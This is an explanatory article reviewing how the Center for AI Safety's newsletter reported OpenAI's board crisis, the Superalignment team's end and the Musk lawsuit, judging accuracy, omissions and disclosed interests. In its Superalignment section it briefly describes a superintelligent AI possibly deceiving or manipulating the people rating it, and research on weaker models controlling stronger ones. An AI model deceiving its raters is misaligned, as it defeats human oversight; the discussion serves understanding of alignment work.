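# How the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter covered OpenAI's governance disputes, 2023 to 2026

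## What is the AI Safety Newsletter, and how was OpenAI governed when the coverage began?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, publishes the AI Safety Newsletter, a free publication about artificial intelligence and its dangers for readers without technical training. Between 2023 and 2026, the newsletter reported on a series of disputes at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, over who should control the company and whose interests those in control had to serve.

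Judging that coverage requires some knowledge of the newsletter, such as how much space an issue has and what its publisher wants. It also requires some knowledge of OpenAI's unusual legal structure, because the first and last disputes depended on it.

### The publisher and its newsletter

Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) after completing a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, according to TIME. The organisation became widely known in May 2023, when it published a short statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, according to VentureBeat. CAIS does technical research, advises policymakers and campaigns in public. Its reach into government has grown, and in a press release of 2 June 2026, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, it announced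 a new institute in Washington to work with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress.

The newsletter comes from an advocacy group, and its writers mostly summarise and comment on other outlets' reporting. A May 2024 story on lobbying, for instance, relies on reporting by Time and Politico. It is fair to judge the newsletter on how well its writers chose among published facts and how accurately they relayed them, but not on whether they broke news about OpenAI.

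The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) probably published the first issue of its *AI Safety Newsletter* in about April 2023. This date is an inference, since issue 14 came out in July 2023 and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes the newsletter as a weekly. It later became less frequent. CAIS published issue 27 in early December 2023 and issue 35 in mid-May 2024, or about one issue every three weeks, and the average gap was much the same over the next two years. The schedule became regular again only in the second half of 2026, with an issue every second Tuesday from 21 July to 24 November. With weeks between most issues, the newsletter could not follow a corporate crisis day by day. Its writers had the advantage of hindsight, so it seems right to hold them to a somewhat higher standard of accuracy.

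Laura Hiscott, Hendrycks and CAIS itself share the byline on all twelve issues from 17 June to 24 November 2026, according to the archive page of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Alice Blair joins them on two. The archive names no separate editor, and readers cannot tell from the shared byline who wrote which sentence. Because Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, puts his own name to the newsletter, his outside commitments are directly relevant to it.

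The AI Safety Newsletter's sign-up page listed over 23,000 subscribers in a copy saved in May 2026. This is the publisher's own count of sign-ups, which always exceeds the number of people who open a given issue, but it leaves out anyone who listens to the audio version or reads the copies that CAIS has posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. No comparable figure exists for November 2023, when the first dispute broke out, and the readership then may have been much smaller.

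### Stories and link items

Issues open with a standard welcome that includes the line "No technical background required." Two or three stories usually follow, each with a heading and several paragraphs. The issue ends with a list of brief items, each a sentence or two long with a link to the details.

Issue 27 of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* is typical, with three stories followed by twelve link items. The stories cover an essay by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, on technologies for defence against catastrophe; the fight over OpenAI's board; and a Senate bill on AI by Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. Issue 35 has three stories and ten link items. By 2026 the writers had added a short preview at the top. In issue 74, from 3 June 2026, most paragraphs in a story begin with a bold sentence that gives the main point. A hurried reader can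 get through a story on the bold sentences alone, so they are a good place to look for framing, meaning what the writers select, lead with, assert in their own voice or leave out.

The newsletter gave much more detail in its stories than in its link items, as two pieces of political news in issue 27 show. In a story on the Senate bill, the Center for AI Safety explained which AI systems the bill covered and that their makers would have to assess the risks every two years and certify their own compliance. The story also described a weakness in enforcement: the Commerce Department could block a model's release only if the company had broken the rules on purpose. The writers also gave their opinion that the bill's approach "may not be enough." Donald Trump's promise to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI was, in hindsight, at least as important, but it got only one sentence in the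 links, which didn't explain what the order required or what would change without it.

Placement is therefore some evidence of what the editors thought important. But news that breaks just before an issue goes out may appear only as a link because nobody had time to write more, so the next issue needs checking too. A link item also has no room for criticism, so its absence from a notice about OpenAI is not evidence that CAIS approved of what OpenAI had done. Whatever the reason an event appears only as a link, readers who rely on the newsletter and do not click through will know that it took place but not why it mattered or who disputed it.

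### The interests CAIS disclosed

In July 2023 Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and later broke with it, launched an AI company called xAI. The Center for AI Safety covered the launch in issue 14, describing xAI as a company that aimed to compete with OpenAI and DeepMind. It also reported that Hendrycks had become an adviser to xAI, and noted in brackets that he had no financial stake in the company and had chosen a token salary of $1.

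The disclosure was prompt and specific, and it came in the story where readers most needed it. Its placement was a little odd, though. The writers were weighing whether xAI would make AI more dangerous, by adding to the competition between companies, or less so, and they presented Hendrycks's appointment, along with Musk's early warnings about AI, as a point in xAI's favour.

Hendrycks's $1 salary and lack of shares remove the simplest concern, that he would make money if xAI overtook OpenAI. But a safety adviser's reputation still depends partly on the company he advises, and Musk, already OpenAI's competitor, also took it to court. The director of CAIS therefore had a past or present connection to one of the two sides in the last of the three disputes.

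Hendrycks held the xAI role until at least April 2025, but it is unclear whether he still held it in 2026. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, described him in November 2024 as an adviser to xAI who had just taken on a similar role at Scale AI, which labels data for training AI systems. In April 2025, a contributor biography for the Singapore Conference on AI, SCAI's *Dan HENDRYCKS* (2025), still listed him as "AI Safety Advisor, xAI", again with a symbolic $1 salary and no equity. The Center for AI Safety's June 2026 press release identified him only as its own executive director, which does not establish whether he still advised xAI.

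The same press release shows a newer link between the two organisations. CAIS had appointed Devin Kim as its president, a post it created for him. Kim came from xAI, where he was an early employee and led work on the tools and infrastructure behind its Grok models. CAIS announced the appointment one day before it published issue 74, which covers the Musk v. Altman trial.

The second disclosure, about lobbying, appeared in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35* in May 2024. A story in that issue reported that the number of groups lobbying the US federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023. It also cited Time's report that OpenAI and Anthropic called for regulation in public but tended to favour permissive or voluntary rules in private meetings. A bracketed note at the end disclosed that the centre's own lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, lobbies for measures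 to reduce "societal-scale risks from AI" and that its filings are public. The note also invited readers to donate.

This interest probably matters more to the OpenAI coverage than the xAI connection does. An organisation that wants binding rules for AI companies can use evidence that the companies cannot govern themselves, and the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss its chief executive is such evidence. The writers therefore have a motive to dwell on the failure of OpenAI's internal safeguards, but not to get the facts wrong. They also have reason to be careful, because their opponents read every issue.

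Some of what is known about CAIS fits poorly with the idea that its newsletter simply takes sides against OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive had signed CAIS's statement on extinction, and issue 14, which announced the xAI role, also credited OpenAI's new Superalignment team with the largest commitment to safety research by any leading AI lab or government. CAIS has also campaigned against Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) told readers that CAIS had led a public statement against the company. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) independently named CAIS as the organiser and reported that the statement went up a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. That campaign came after all three OpenAI disputes, so it cannot have shaped the earlier coverage.

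CAIS also had an interest through its funding. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that more than 90% of it came through Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Readers of issues 14, 27 and 35 learned about the director's one-dollar salary but not about this funding.

### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2023

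OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Large language models are expensive to train, and in 2019 its leaders created a for-profit company to help raise the money. They placed it under the nonprofit, which was to keep legal control. The Center for AI Safety gave a sound description of this arrangement in issue 27 of its newsletter.

Nonprofit control means that a charity has the final legal say over a business. OpenAI's nonprofit board exercised this control through its power to select and remove the chief executive, who ran the for-profit company. Shareholders in an ordinary business elect the directors and can replace a board that angers them, but OpenAI's investors had no such vote. The sitting directors chose new directors themselves, as the boards of many charities do.

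In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked for the company they were supposed to oversee: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

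These six directors had a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, while directors of a charity, which has no shareholders, owe it to the charitable purpose. OpenAI's stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs well across a wide range of mental tasks as people do, benefits all of humanity. The board could therefore lawfully make a decision that cost investors a lot of money, provided the directors believed in good faith that it served this purpose. The structure gave them no comparable power over the staff, who could resign, or over Microsoft, the largest minority investor, whose money and computers the company needed.

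The for-profit company also capped investors' returns, originally at 100 times what they had put in, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. This safeguard was separate from the board's control of the company, which gave the board the power to stop the company from doing something.

In a later restructuring, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a public benefit written into its charter. Unlike a charity's directors, who must put the mission first, a PBC's directors have wide discretion over how much weight to give it, and they normally answer to shareholders who can vote them out. A nonprofit can still control a PBC if it keeps the power to appoint the PBC's directors, so the legal form of the business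 does not by itself determine who controls it.

### The three disputes

- **17 to 21 November 2023:** OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and four days later the company announced an agreement for his return.
- **May 2024:** Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led the Superalignment team, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team.
- **2024 to 2026:** Musk and other critics fought OpenAI over the nonprofit's control of its business, a conflict that led to the Musk v. Altman trial of 2026.

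## How did the newsletter report the removal and return of Sam Altman?

Issue 27 of the AI Safety Newsletter came out on 7 December 2023, 20 days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. It was the first issue since the firing, according to the Center for AI Safety's list of issues on the Effective Altruism Forum. The retrospective runs to about 600 words and comes second in the issue, after the story on Vitalik Buterin's essay. It sets out only to "review the known facts". The forum credits Hendrycks and three colleagues with the issue. Hendrycks was advising OpenAI's competitor xAI at the time, and the story does not repeat the July disclosure of that role.

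### The retrospective and the record

The AI Safety Newsletter sensibly began with the nonprofit board's legal power over the business, since the firing makes little sense without it. It also mentioned a recent change that would raise the cap on investors' returns by 20% a year from 2025. It did not explain that a cap growing at that rate doubles about every four years, which leaves less and less of any very large profit for the nonprofit.

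In its report on the firing, the newsletter said the board "consisted of" Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, and that Greg Brockman lost his position as chair. A careful reader could infer that Brockman had been a director, but nothing in the story shows that Altman was one too. The story therefore makes the event look like outside overseers dismissing a manager, when four of six directors had acted against the other two. The board's makeup also helps explain the timing. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* from October 2025, Sutskever said under oath that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened through a series of departures.

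The retrospective then described a paper Toner had co-written, which criticised OpenAI for speeding up AI development by releasing ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for holding back its model, Claude. Altman confronted her about it and, according to press reports that the newsletter relayed, tried to play directors against each other to get her off the board. Later reporting supports this. In *OpenAI #12* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised an investigation by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, who found that Altman had told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave, though McCauley had not said so. Sutskever also objected to the paper. He testified that he found it "a strange article", thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and at one point supported removing Toner.

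The clearest factual error concerns Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, whom the board made interim chief executive. The newsletter reported that within a few days both she and Brockman "had resigned". Of the two, only Brockman had resigned. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, whom the story never names. The writers could have known this from the staff petition they described, in which employees complained that the directors had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company", according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Eight days before issue 27, Fortune (2023) had also reported that Murati moved to rehire Altman while she was interim chief.

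The mistake about Murati may have some basis in fact. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. But Murati did not resign, and she was the first person to sign the staff petition. The error makes it look as if she, like Brockman, quit over Altman's treatment. The newsletter also leaves out Shear, whom the board chose as a second replacement rather than take Altman back, and the staff held that choice against the board.

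Other sources support the rest of the passage on the staff. More than 750 employees signed the petition, by Field's count. The Center for AI Safety wrote that Toner had "reportedly" said that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission", and Sutskever later confirmed under oath that she had said this. He said she was responding to executives who had told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission.

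The newsletter's story states in bold type that "Microsoft tries to poach OpenAI employees", which makes Microsoft look opportunistic. Messages that came out at the 2026 trial suggest that Microsoft was helping Altman return. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had jointly rejected D'Angelo's proposal for a new board, and Murati told Altman she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Microsoft's job offers probably did more to bring Altman back than to take staff away from OpenAI, because they made the employees' threat to leave credible.

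The newsletter listed the directors under the settlement: Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, who stayed on. It also mentioned a non-voting seat for Microsoft and "an internal investigation" of Altman's behaviour. It did not mention that Altman and Brockman had come back without their board seats, or that some of the terms were concessions by Altman's side. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, from late November, reported that Altman's side first demanded that every director resign. By holding out, the directors kept D'Angelo on the board and won an independent investigation and a say in new appointments.

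The retrospective ends by noting "a time of significant change in OpenAI's internal governance structure". It contains no lesson about AI safety, although CAIS had an obvious interest in including one.

### The charge of dishonesty

The newsletter went beyond the known facts on one point. The board had accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it. The newsletter remarked that the board's announcement contained no "specific examples of Altman's deception", which takes the deception for granted. "Deception" is also a stronger word than the board's, because a chief executive can fail to be candid by keeping quiet, without leading anyone to believe something false. The writers had press reports but no finding by anyone who had examined the evidence, and they did not include Altman's side.

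On 8 December 2023, the day after issue 27, OpenAI announced that a committee of Taylor and Summers had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had given an accurate public account of its reasons and had acted within its broad discretion. But it also found that the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The lawyers attributed the firing to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances as the cause. OpenAI announced at the same time that Altman would rejoin the board.

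The summary does not specify whether Altman had misled anyone. The directors could have stated their reasons accurately and still been wrong about the facts. OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not publish the report itself. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, got their board seats through the deal that brought Altman back, though Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

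Even so, the review was the most thorough account anyone had yet produced, and readers of issue 27 knew that an investigation was coming. *AI Safety Newsletter #32* came out the day before OpenAI announced the results, so it could not have covered them. The next issue, *AI Safety Newsletter #33*, came out on 11 April and did not mention the review in its stories or links. Lack of space hardly explains the omission, since the issue covered the resignation of the chief executive of Stability AI, a much smaller company, and included more than two dozen link items, one of them on Anguilla's income from .ai web addresses.

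The omission had a cost in June 2024, when the newsletter covered an interview that Toner had given about the firing. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #37*, the writers introduced her account by saying there had been "little public knowledge" of what the board's charge meant. They then gave her three reasons:

- Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, the company's investment fund.
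- He had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.
- He had tried to remove her from the board after she published her paper.

The newsletter attributed all this to Toner, which was an improvement on "Altman's deception". But its own retrospective had included the third reason six months earlier, and WilmerHale's findings, which readers could have weighed against her account, had been public for three months. A link to the review in an intervening issue would not have fixed this, because the June story presents Toner's case without a response.

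Hagey's reporting, as Mowshowitz summarised it, adds detail to two of the reasons. Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner discovered that it had approved only one. Altman also described his ownership of the fund as a temporary arrangement for tax reasons. These details don't necessarily contradict WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the cause, because a director can object to receiving false information about a safety check without thinking the product is dangerous.

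### Testimony under oath

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced much stronger evidence. Sutskever testified in his deposition that he had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it to them as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". He confirmed the accusation at the trial in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

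OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, showed that Sutskever had checked little of the memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo claimed that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He said it "didn't occur" to him to speak to others named in the memo. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and he called the process that led to the firing rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience.

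Murati's testimony is harder to dismiss because she described her own dealings with Altman. She said he told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* recounts one example, in which Altman said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go before the deployment safety board. In Hagey's version, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said so, and the company's head lawyer denied it. Sutskever had also included this episode in his memo, but under questioning he conceded that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed the review.

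Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner testified there had been "no one single cause" for Altman's removal, but a pattern of behavior involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman rejected the witnesses' portrayal of him as dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The jury decided the case on the timing of Musk's lawsuit, so it did not have to choose between the two accounts.

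On balance, the testimony gives the newsletter's word "deception" far better support than it had in 2023. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little to gain by damaging it. He did have a grievance, though. He believed Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Neither he nor Murati kept supporting Altman's removal. Sutskever said he changed sides to save the company from destruction. Murati, in Toner's words, was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Altman denies the accusation of deception, and no court has ruled on it.

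Sutskever also said that on the weekend after the firing, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. The retrospective does not mention this. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and recalled Toner as its most supportive director. The talks soon ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic had raised. This is one participant's memory, and he did not know which side had approached the other, but it would have given readers a reason to look more closely at the paper's praise for Anthropic.

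*AISN #73* returned to the firing in May 2026, focusing on text messages from the trial. It quoted Murati telling Altman that things were "directionally very bad" and remarked on the intensity of the episode. The quotation is accurate and comes from an exchange of 78 messages over 14 hours, which Field describes at length. The issue did not address whether Altman had misled the board, although the trial had just produced plenty of evidence on that question, including testimony from Sutskever, Murati, Toner and Altman himself. The newsletter had earlier treated the deception as fact on thin evidence.

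The newsletter also missed a chance to correct issue 27, whose online text still says that Murati resigned. In the same exchange, she told Altman that the directors wanted a new chief executive that night, "not me".

### Other accounts of the firing

In late November 2023, the press offered many theories about why the board had removed Altman. The Columbia Journalism Review summarized the main ones, including a supposed research breakthrough called Q* and a conflict between Altman's haste and the caution of Toner, whom it described as a leading figure in effective altruism. The newsletter mentioned neither Q* nor effective altruism. Leaving out Q* looks wise, since Platformer reported that the board had never received the letter about it that Reuters had described. The omission of effective altruism is a little awkward, because Toner had a past association with Open Philanthropy, the main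 channel for CAIS's funding. OpenAI's lawyer brought up that association at Sutskever's deposition.

Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of catastrophe from AI seriously, was much blunter. He concluded in 2023 that Altman had lied to directors about one another and deserved to lose his job, and that Altman's allies had spread a false story that AI safety was the motive. WilmerHale and Murati both support his view of the motive, and Murati called her concerns "completely management related". In 2025 Mowshowitz went further and argued that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they were lying about what had happened. Sutskever's deposition, taken later that year, suggests that the directors may instead have honestly believed accusations that nobody had properly checked.

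Despite its mild tone, the newsletter's account resembles Mowshowitz's in treating Altman's dishonesty as the cause of his removal. But the only details it gives about his quarrel with Toner concern a paper on the pace of AI development, so a reader could easily conclude that Altman was removed over safety, the explanation Mowshowitz was trying to refute.

Gizmodo's *After OpenAI's Blowup, It Seems Pretty Clear* reached the harshest conclusion, that corporate AI safety had "flunked its first big test". Its writer largely accepted that the board had acted over the speed of development, while admitting that nobody had made the reasons public. Later evidence counts against that motive, but the argument about power still holds because it does not depend on why the directors acted. They had the legal right to remove Altman, but the staff and Microsoft made the decision impossible to sustain. The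 newsletter's writers had all the facts for this argument. They began with the board's authority over the chief executive and then described its collapse within four days, but never asked whether nonprofit control could work at OpenAI.

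## How did it report the departures of Sutskever and Leike and the end of the Superalignment team?

CAIS ran a full story on OpenAI's Superalignment team when it started in July 2023, but never reported that OpenAI had shut it down. Its closest coverage was a two-sentence notice in May 2024 that the team's leaders had resigned, published a day before news of the closure.

### The launch and the compute pledge

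The Center for AI Safety opened issue 14 with the team's launch and explained it well. OpenAI believed that superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people, could arrive within the decade and could cause human extinction if it did not act as people intended. Alignment means getting AI to act as people intend. OpenAI's main alignment method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model on those ratings. This works while people can tell good behaviour from bad, but a superintelligent system might deceive or manipulate the people rating it, and they would have no way to know.

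OpenAI planned to get around this by automating the supervision. The team would build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human and run it on vast amounts of computing power, or compute. That system would align a somewhat more capable one, which would align the next, and so on. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. The newsletter cautioned that technical work would not be enough, because people's intentions conflict, and that alignment may need permanent attention, because nobody can solve it once and for all.

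The newsletter described OpenAI's compute pledge less carefully. It reported that OpenAI had "dedicated 20% of their compute to alignment", and called this the largest such commitment to date, though perhaps still too little, since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had suggested that labs give about half of their resources. But OpenAI had promised less. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes the announcement, which offered 20% of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". If OpenAI spread that evenly, the team would get 5% a year of what the company had in July 2023, and a shrinking share of its actual total as it bought more chips. The pledge therefore fell much further short of Hinton's half than the newsletter suggested. The word "dedicated" also implied that OpenAI had already provided the compute, when it had only promised to.

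### Two sentences in issue 35

The Center for AI Safety's *Lobbying on AI Regulation*, issue 35 of the newsletter, came out on 16 May 2024. The first of its ten link items reported that Ilya Sutskever had left OpenAI "following his role in Sam Altman's brief ouster in November", and that Jan Leike, "co-lead of the Superalignment team", had also resigned.

The newsletter could not have given Leike's reasons, because he posted only "I resigned" on 15 May and did not explain why until 17 May, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. But it could have mentioned that Sutskever also led the team. Issue 14 had not named either leader, so a reader of both issues would have thought that a safety researcher and a participant in an old boardroom fight had left, and would not have known that the team had lost both its leaders in the same week.

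Wired and other outlets confirmed on 17 May that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team. As with the WilmerHale review in March, the newsletter had published an issue just before the news broke and did not cover it in the next one.

Issue 36, *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* (30 May), makes the omission worse. Its list of links included OpenAI's safety update and the formation of its safety and security committee. A reader who relied on the newsletter would have concluded that OpenAI was adding to its safety work, without learning that it had just closed the Superalignment team, which it once presented as its answer to the gravest danger. Lack of space does not explain the omission, since the same list includes items on armed robot dogs in Chinese military exercises and xAI's new valuation.

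Issue 37, from June, does not mention the closure either, and nor do issues 38 to 44 or issue 46. In issue 45, a special edition, the Center for AI Safety (2024) reviewed its own work for the year. Several of these issues did carry related news as brief items:

- **9 July 2024, issue 38:** Sutskever had started a new lab, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (*Supreme Court Decision Could Limit Federal Ability to Regulate AI*).
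- **29 July, issue 39:** Whistleblowers said OpenAI had rushed its testing of the model GPT-4o in a single week (*Implications of a Trump Administration for AI Policy*).
- **21 August, issue 40:** John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, had left for Anthropic (*California AI Legislation*).
- **11 September, issue 41:** Sutskever's lab had raised $1 billion (*The Next Generation of Compute Scale*).
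- **1 October, issue 42:** Mira Murati had resigned as chief technology officer, along with the research executives Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph (*Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*).

The newsletter thus followed Sutskever's career more closely than the fate of the work he had left behind.

### Leike's criticism and the missing compute

The day after issue 35, Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Leike helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which issue 14 had described as inadequate for superintelligence, so he was unusually well placed to judge whether OpenAI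 was working seriously on a replacement.

Kahn's article, published four days later, supported the complaint about compute. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. The sources said executives routinely turned down the team's requests and McGrew delivered the refusals. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI's plan for automated alignment research needed enormous amounts of compute, as the newsletter had explained, so a shortage put the whole plan in doubt.

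The anonymous sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said it had been there from the start. Sutskever did not return to work afterward, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to win arguments over chips. It is also hard to say exactly when OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had defined it. One source said the team never learned whether to expect equal yearly portions, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. On that last reading, OpenAI could have claimed in May 2024 that it still had time, but that claim was hardly credible once it had closed the team and moved its roughly 25 members elsewhere in the company.

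OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and Brockman had already answered Leike in public. They thanked him, wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work", and set out an approach based on rigorous testing of models under development, with less emphasis on theories about future ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* called the statement "lengthy but ultimately vague" and reported, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its general safety research. Altman and Brockman described a coherent alternative to a separate team, but they did not explain why the team went without the chips OpenAI had promised it.

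Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, a law professor's essay published eight days before issue 36, concluded from the departures that OpenAI had probably abandoned its concern about catastrophic risk. He reasoned that people who fear AI would not give up jobs at the leading lab, where they could do the most good, unless the company had stopped supporting their work. He also argued that Sutskever and Leike could both have had prestigious jobs making AI more capable, so they were not clinging to an obsolete specialism.

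This argument works well for Leike, who gave his reasons, but less well for Sutskever, who had helped fire his chief executive and had not been back to work for six months. Salib also concludes too quickly from the team's closure that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* argues that separate safety teams can create an "us vs. them" relationship with the rest of a company and turn safety into paperwork, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect because the Superalignment team did core research. On this view, a company might reasonably spread its safety researchers across other groups. The refused requests for compute are better evidence for Salib's conclusion than the reorganisation is, but the newsletter reported neither.

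### The argument against voluntary commitments

The lead story of issue 36 covered promises of this kind made at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen technology organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, had agreed to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, stay within them, and potentially halt development if they could not. The newsletter compared these commitments to responsible scaling policies, Anthropic's term for a company's rules on what safeguards it needs as its models become more powerful.

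The writers accepted that such policies are useful as one layer of protection among several. But they argued that campaigners had already got most of what they could from them, and that companies can break them "without serious repercussions". They said governments must impose binding rules because pressure for profit wears down safety practices even at well-meaning companies. They suggested starting with the makers and owners of AI chips, because chips are scarce and every developer needs them.

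For support, the newsletter cited an essay in the Economist by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who drew on their time on OpenAI's board to argue that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. It reported the essay's conclusion but left out the experience behind it. It described the two only as former board members, without mentioning that they had voted to fire Altman and lost their seats in the settlement. Readers needed to know this history because it gave Toner and McCauley both first-hand knowledge and a grievance.

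Oddly, the story omits Kahn's report, published nine days earlier, that OpenAI, one of the companies that signed in Seoul, had failed to deliver on its best-known voluntary safety promise, which the newsletter had praised. No other recent event supported the story's argument so well. The omission makes it hard to believe that the writers were looking for ways to attack OpenAI. More likely, they thought they had dealt with the departures in issue 35.

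In a long comment below the story, one reader agreed that voluntary commitments are not enough but disputed the claim that companies can break them with few consequences. The commenter argued that a company that abandons a promise looks hypocritical to the public, regulators and its own staff. It may also be liable for deceptive advertising if it used the promise to sell a product, or for misleading shareholders if it is publicly traded. Large organisations find it easier to create teams and procedures than to get rid of them, and in many industries voluntary rules were the first step towards law. The commenter also thought it discouraging for companies to adopt a policy and then hear that it "didn't mean anything anyway".

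The Superalignment case supports some of this. OpenAI's reputation did suffer among its staff and in the press. But it was not publicly traded, and it disbanded the team in under a year. More importantly, these penalties all depend on outsiders being able to tell that a company has broken its word. The compute pledge had no agreed measure, and the public learned of the shortfall only because people inside the company talked to a journalist. The commenter's point about law holds up best, because legislators can write a promise into statute whether or not the company that made it kept it. The newsletter was right on the main question, but it only asserted that companies could break their commitments, when it needed to show readers a broken one.

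### The employees' letter and the criticism of Anthropic

Issue 37, *US Launches Antitrust Investigations*, dealt more directly with the discontent inside OpenAI. It reported an open letter from a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees. The group warned that AI companies might hide risks from governments and the public, and asked for the freedom to raise such concerns without retaliation.

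The story connected the letter to nondisparagement agreements, which forbade departing employees to criticise the company. OpenAI had asked people who left to sign them or risk losing their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, typically worth millions of dollars. The newsletter added that OpenAI had promised to end the practice. This is accurate and clear, but Kahn's account is harsher because he reports that the agreements barred former staff from even acknowledging that the clause existed. He also includes Altman's defence, which the newsletter left out. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity.

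These contracts also help explain why outsiders knew little about the Superalignment team's problems. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both. If the newsletter had included a sentence on the team's closure, readers could have seen what employees were worried about and why people who knew about it kept quiet.

After a paragraph on Toner's reasons for removing Altman, the story turned to Anthropic. The newsletter made five complaints:

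- Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, had apparently argued against important proposals for regulation.
- The company had joined TechNet, a lobbying group that opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety.
- It had released its Claude 3 model without giving it to the UK AI Safety Institute for testing first, despite what looked like a commitment to do so.
- Critics accused it of exaggerating the importance of some of its safety research.
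- Little was known about the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company focused on safety.

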